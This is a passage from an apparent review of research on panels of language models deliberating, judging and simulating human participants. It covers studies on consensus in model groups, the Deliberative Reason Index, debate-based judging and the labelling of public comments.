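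*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reached a far more negative result. Five small models, now outdated, each drafted answers to 270 questions, and the researchers compared four ways of choosing a draft. In the baseline, the stronger model GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In two of the three "deliberation" methods, the weaker GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts or scored them against several criteria, without any discussion. Only the third was a debate, in which a model defended each draft and GPT-4o chose the winner. The baseline won 82.5% of the time and the debate won 13.8%.

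The four win rates add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of a single contest. They don't measure how often each method produced a correct answer, and a method that was nearly as good as the baseline every time could still have won almost none of the time. GPT-4o also graded the contest, and the baseline's answers were the ones GPT-4o had already picked as the best.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, used as a second grader, agreed with 78.1% of the wins GPT-4o gave the baseline, which implies it favoured the baseline on at least 64% of all questions. So the baseline's lead is probably real, but smaller than the headline figure suggests. The questions came with reference answers, so counting correct answers would have been a fairer test.

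The four studies disagree less than their headlines do, because they compare discussion with different things:

| Task | Discussion compared with | Standard | Result for discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare replies and score summaries | Single judges | Human ratings | About equal |
| Find faulty steps | The best juror | Human labels | Much better, mostly from combining lists |
| Estimate, rate and forecast | The average of separate answers | True counts, editors' decisions, known sabotage and match results | Better |
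| Choose among five drafts | A stronger model's choice | The same model's preference | Much worse |

Averaging the models' judgments is fairly easy to beat because it gives the worst model as much weight as the best. A strong single judge is much harder to beat, except on tasks like finding faults, where each model may notice something different.

### Do models disagree as people do?

All these studies score a panel by its final answer. But organisers often hold a workshop to learn what particular people think. A panel of models is useful for that purpose only if its members agree and disagree as those people would.

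Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this by replaying 100 recorded group discussions with models in place of the people. The groups had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is E and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.

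Each model started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion, so the models began with the same disagreements as the people. Shao ran them on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a chat mode and a reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which makes the human groups look more divided than they were. Among the groups where everybody posted, 45 in all, 51.1% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the model groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but another comparison, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

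The models often agreed on a wrong answer. These figures cover all 100 groups, including those with silent members:

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Models, chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Models, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

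The reworded puzzle used words such as "maple" and "lantern" in place of the letters and numbers. The reasoning mode may have done well on the original because the famous puzzle was in its training data. On the reworded version, its groups were almost unanimous and usually wrong, so an evaluator could not have used their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The models seem to have reached consensus for different reasons in chat mode and reasoning mode. When Shao hid the other members' messages, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on reading those messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so most groups would have agreed without discussion. Telling the models to stay in role reduced consensus somewhat, but reminding them of their starting belief at every turn didn't reduce it further.

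Private ratings after the discussion may not reveal much either. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked each model for one after the discussions about sabotage, 417 of 447 ratings matched the agreed number exactly.

Shao also tried a question with no correct answer, replaying a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. This time, the models' assigned opinions shifted less than the students' opinions had. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 students in five groups. But if the error can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

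### Polite discussions among similar models

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied questions of value on a much larger scale, using 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss policy. Each of the 1,980 runs used five models. The models completed the same survey as the assembly members, before and after two rounds of discussion, and a third of the runs left out the discussion for comparison.

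The models scored almost the same as people on respect, justification and engagement with others, averaging 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for people. But the models' opinions were much more similar to one another than people's were. Before discussion, the average distance between two members' survey answers was about 6.5 for models and 18.8 for people. After discussion, people's answers were 1.2 closer together, while the models' were slightly further apart.

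Some of this similarity came from the design, because most groups consisted of copies of one model with its randomness set to the minimum. Groups that mixed models from different companies were more varied, but their starting distance was still only about 9.5.

Flechtner's main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, doesn't reward agreement. It asks whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences, so two people can disagree sharply and still score well. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how closely their views on the reasons correlate (r) and how closely their rankings of the policies correlate (p). With n pairs, the index is

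DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |r − p|

A pair whose correlations are 0.6 for reasons and 0.5 for policies would score 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 on its own. Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but by only 0.03 among models that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Those models gained most on a local question about a bridge, and their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on a Swedish city's begging policy.

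Flechtner gave the models different personas, based on clusters of real survey answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human figure, but the index still didn't improve. In the human assemblies, people had moved closer mainly in the policies they preferred, whereas the models moved closer only in the reasons they accepted. This pilot had just 60 runs on three topics, but it suggests that different opening opinions are not enough to make models deliberate as people do.

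### How models handle questions that divide people

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions without a consensus answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models, all now outdated. When the models answered directly and could choose "debatable", they often stayed neutral. When they had to compare two answers, one for each side, they declared a tie much less often, even though the instructions allowed one.

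The judges may not have taken sides on the questions themselves, because a judge can prefer the better-argued answer without having a view on live music. But a developer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell that people are divided. A model judge could give an equally confident verdict on the phone offer, which the payroll clerk accepts and the hospice volunteer doesn't.

Debate didn't solve the problem. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy judged them. On most kinds of question, these judges also declared fewer ties than you would expect from the models' direct answers. When the researchers mixed different models, the share of ties depended mainly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance, but the share of ties could stay steady even if some verdicts changed.

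Models can also lose the details that make a case difficult when they discuss it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used personal dilemmas from Reddit that people had not agreed on, and gave each model part of the evidence, so that each group as a whole started with all the critical facts. After three rounds of discussion, the group retained 46.5% of those facts, and the average member retained 18.3%. In the leave example, one such fact is that the man is grieving, and the volunteer's objection depends on it.

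### Can a person add something the models missed?

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. Four models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But when they labelled each comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave similar labels for only 1.4% of comments. An official who relied on one model would get a good count of supporters and opponents, but the summary of their arguments would depend heavily on which model the official chose.

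When the four models had to choose from 17 expert-written categories, they all agreed on 29.9% of comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed disagreements rather than resolving them, because the models could no longer give a reading that wasn't on it.

A human annotator and the four models labeled 40 comments separately, then saw other labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a model's earlier framing, and nine introduced a framing that had not appeared in the first round.

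One of these comments came from a trainee dietitian, who supported the rule because many families lack the money and access to eat well. The models' labels were about access to food and nutrition. The annotator first wrote that the rule would improve the health of less affluent people, then broadened this to the health of the population. None of the models used that framing, but a quotation one of them had selected prompted the change.

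Llama introduced 12 new framings, more than the annotator, so the study doesn't show that only people can find them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini introduced none. The counts don't show whether the new labels were better than the old ones, and another annotator might have made different changes.

### Predicting a label and standing in for people

If a panel of models only has to predict the correct label, it doesn't matter whether the models argue as people do. An evaluator who wants to detect unrequested offers can test the panel on messages with known answers. The evaluator can use the same test to check whether one good model, or a combined list of every model's findings, would do as well for less money.

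An answer key can't settle a question when people's views are the evidence. If an organiser tells three models to play the clerk, the teacher and the volunteer, the model playing the volunteer may well object to the phone offer. That would be useful before a workshop, because the organiser could plan to ask about the offer. But the objection is only a prediction of what a hospice volunteer might say. Running the panel 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of how often the model objects, but it would not add any real volunteers' views to the evidence.

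To check the prediction, the organiser would have to ask real volunteers, and a good match on one topic might not mean a good match on the next. Simulated participants also can't make a decision more legitimate, because nobody affected by it has taken part.

Najera and colleagues propose a more modest role for the models, helping people decide what to read. A person would focus on the comments for which the models' interpretations differ. This could save a lot of time, but it would miss any comment that all the models misinterpret in the same way, so the person should also read a random sample of the comments for which the interpretations match.
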